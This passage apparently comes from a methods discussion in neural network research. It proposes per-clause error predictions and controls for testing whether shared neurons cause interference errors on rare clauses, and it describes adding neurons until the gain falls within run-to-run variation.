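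If interference causes the errors, common clauses should dominate the shared neurons, and a clause split should reduce errors most on the rare ones. The prediction should be about the error on each clause, because the four rarest clauses make up less than an eighth of a balanced data set and overall accuracy would hide much of the effect. One control could be the uneven split that puts seven clauses on one copy of each neuron. Most of the sharing would remain, so most of the benefit should disappear. A second control would give the dense network extra examples of the rare clauses, to test whether the errors come from too few training examples.

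The experimenter could then add neurons until the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. For FPE on CLIP inputs, the gain drops below one point at 32 neurons. Sometimes the experimenter can find a limit by simple counting before any training, as with the number of variables in the 2-SAT transformer.
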